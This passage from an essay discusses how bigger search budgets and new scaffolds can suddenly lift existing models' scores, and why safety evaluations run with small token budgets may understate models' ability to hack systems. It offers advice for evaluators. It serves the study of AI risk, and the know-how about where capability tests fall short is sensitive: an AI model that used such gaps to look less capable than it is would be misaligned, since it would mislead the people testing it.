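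Performance also usually rises smoothly with the size of a search, as it did for o1 and in Hex. The premise can still hold, because people can make a search much larger in one day. If every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points, a company that goes from $1 to $1,000 per problem will see its score rise by 30 points at once. McLaughlin's point about not having to wait for a new model is about this kind of jump. o3's higher score on ARC-AGI with a larger budget is a real but modest example.

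A jump like this is sudden only when plotted against time, and it would surprise only someone who had measured just the low-cost end of the curve. It is also hard to repeat, because the next 30 points in the example would cost $1 million per problem. The jumps would continue only if the fourth premise also held.

### A new scaffold for an existing model

The weaker claim that a new scaffold can suddenly raise an existing model's ability, without compounding gains or a break in the capability trend, is much easier to defend.

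Aschenbrenner gives two examples. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the issues in SWE-bench by itself and 14–23% with the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent, though he said he did not know how well Devin worked in practice. On tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4's score rose from 5% for the base model to 20% for the version OpenAI released, and later to nearly 40%. Better training after release explains part of that last rise.

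Scaffolds may matter less as developers train more of these skills into the model. HarnessFlow, for example, gained less with the full GPT-5.4 than with the mini version. But simple changes had a large effect on the newer models in McFadyen and colleagues' study. Letting them submit more than one answer, which needs no tree and hardly any new software, raised the average score on SWE-Bench Pro by 14.4 points.

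### What this means for safety evaluations

Developers and governments use evaluations to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. If they test it with one attempt, a small budget and no scaffold, they may approve a model that becomes dangerous when somebody gives it more attempts, a larger budget and a scaffold. If people have already downloaded the weights by then, the developer can't take the model back.

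McFadyen and colleagues found that tests with ordinary token budgets can greatly understate models' hacking ability. On 71 exercises in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. In a simulated 32-step attack on a network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. These scores are therefore lower bounds, especially since the researchers deliberately used simple methods that anyone could copy.

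A fixed budget can also hide progress from one model to the next. Newer models solved harder tasks when they had enough tokens, and solved them more reliably, so a test with a small budget may increasingly underrate them. The researchers give evaluators three main pieces of advice:

- Report performance as a curve over a wide range of budgets instead of a single score.
- State the conditions of the test, such as how many answers a model may submit and what it learns after each one.
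- Compare old and new models at the same budgets and under the same conditions.

The curve shows what a government or a large criminal group could do at the expensive end, and what almost anyone could do at the cheap end.

The dispute about reinforcement learning gives another reason to test with many attempts. Suppose a model writes a working attack once in 300 tries. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has about a 3% chance of seeing one. An attacker who can check each program automatically might find one within an afternoon. But in a real attack, failed attempts can alert the defenders, so a test that allows unlimited attempts may overstate the danger.

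Evaluators also have to allow for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. Suppose that a model scores 20% on a test of dangerous skills with 10 million tokens, that its score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, and that 50% would be unacceptable. At that rate, the model reaches 50% at 10 billion tokens, which may seem too expensive to be a risk. With a new scaffold that adds 15 points at every budget, it would reach 50% at about 320 million.
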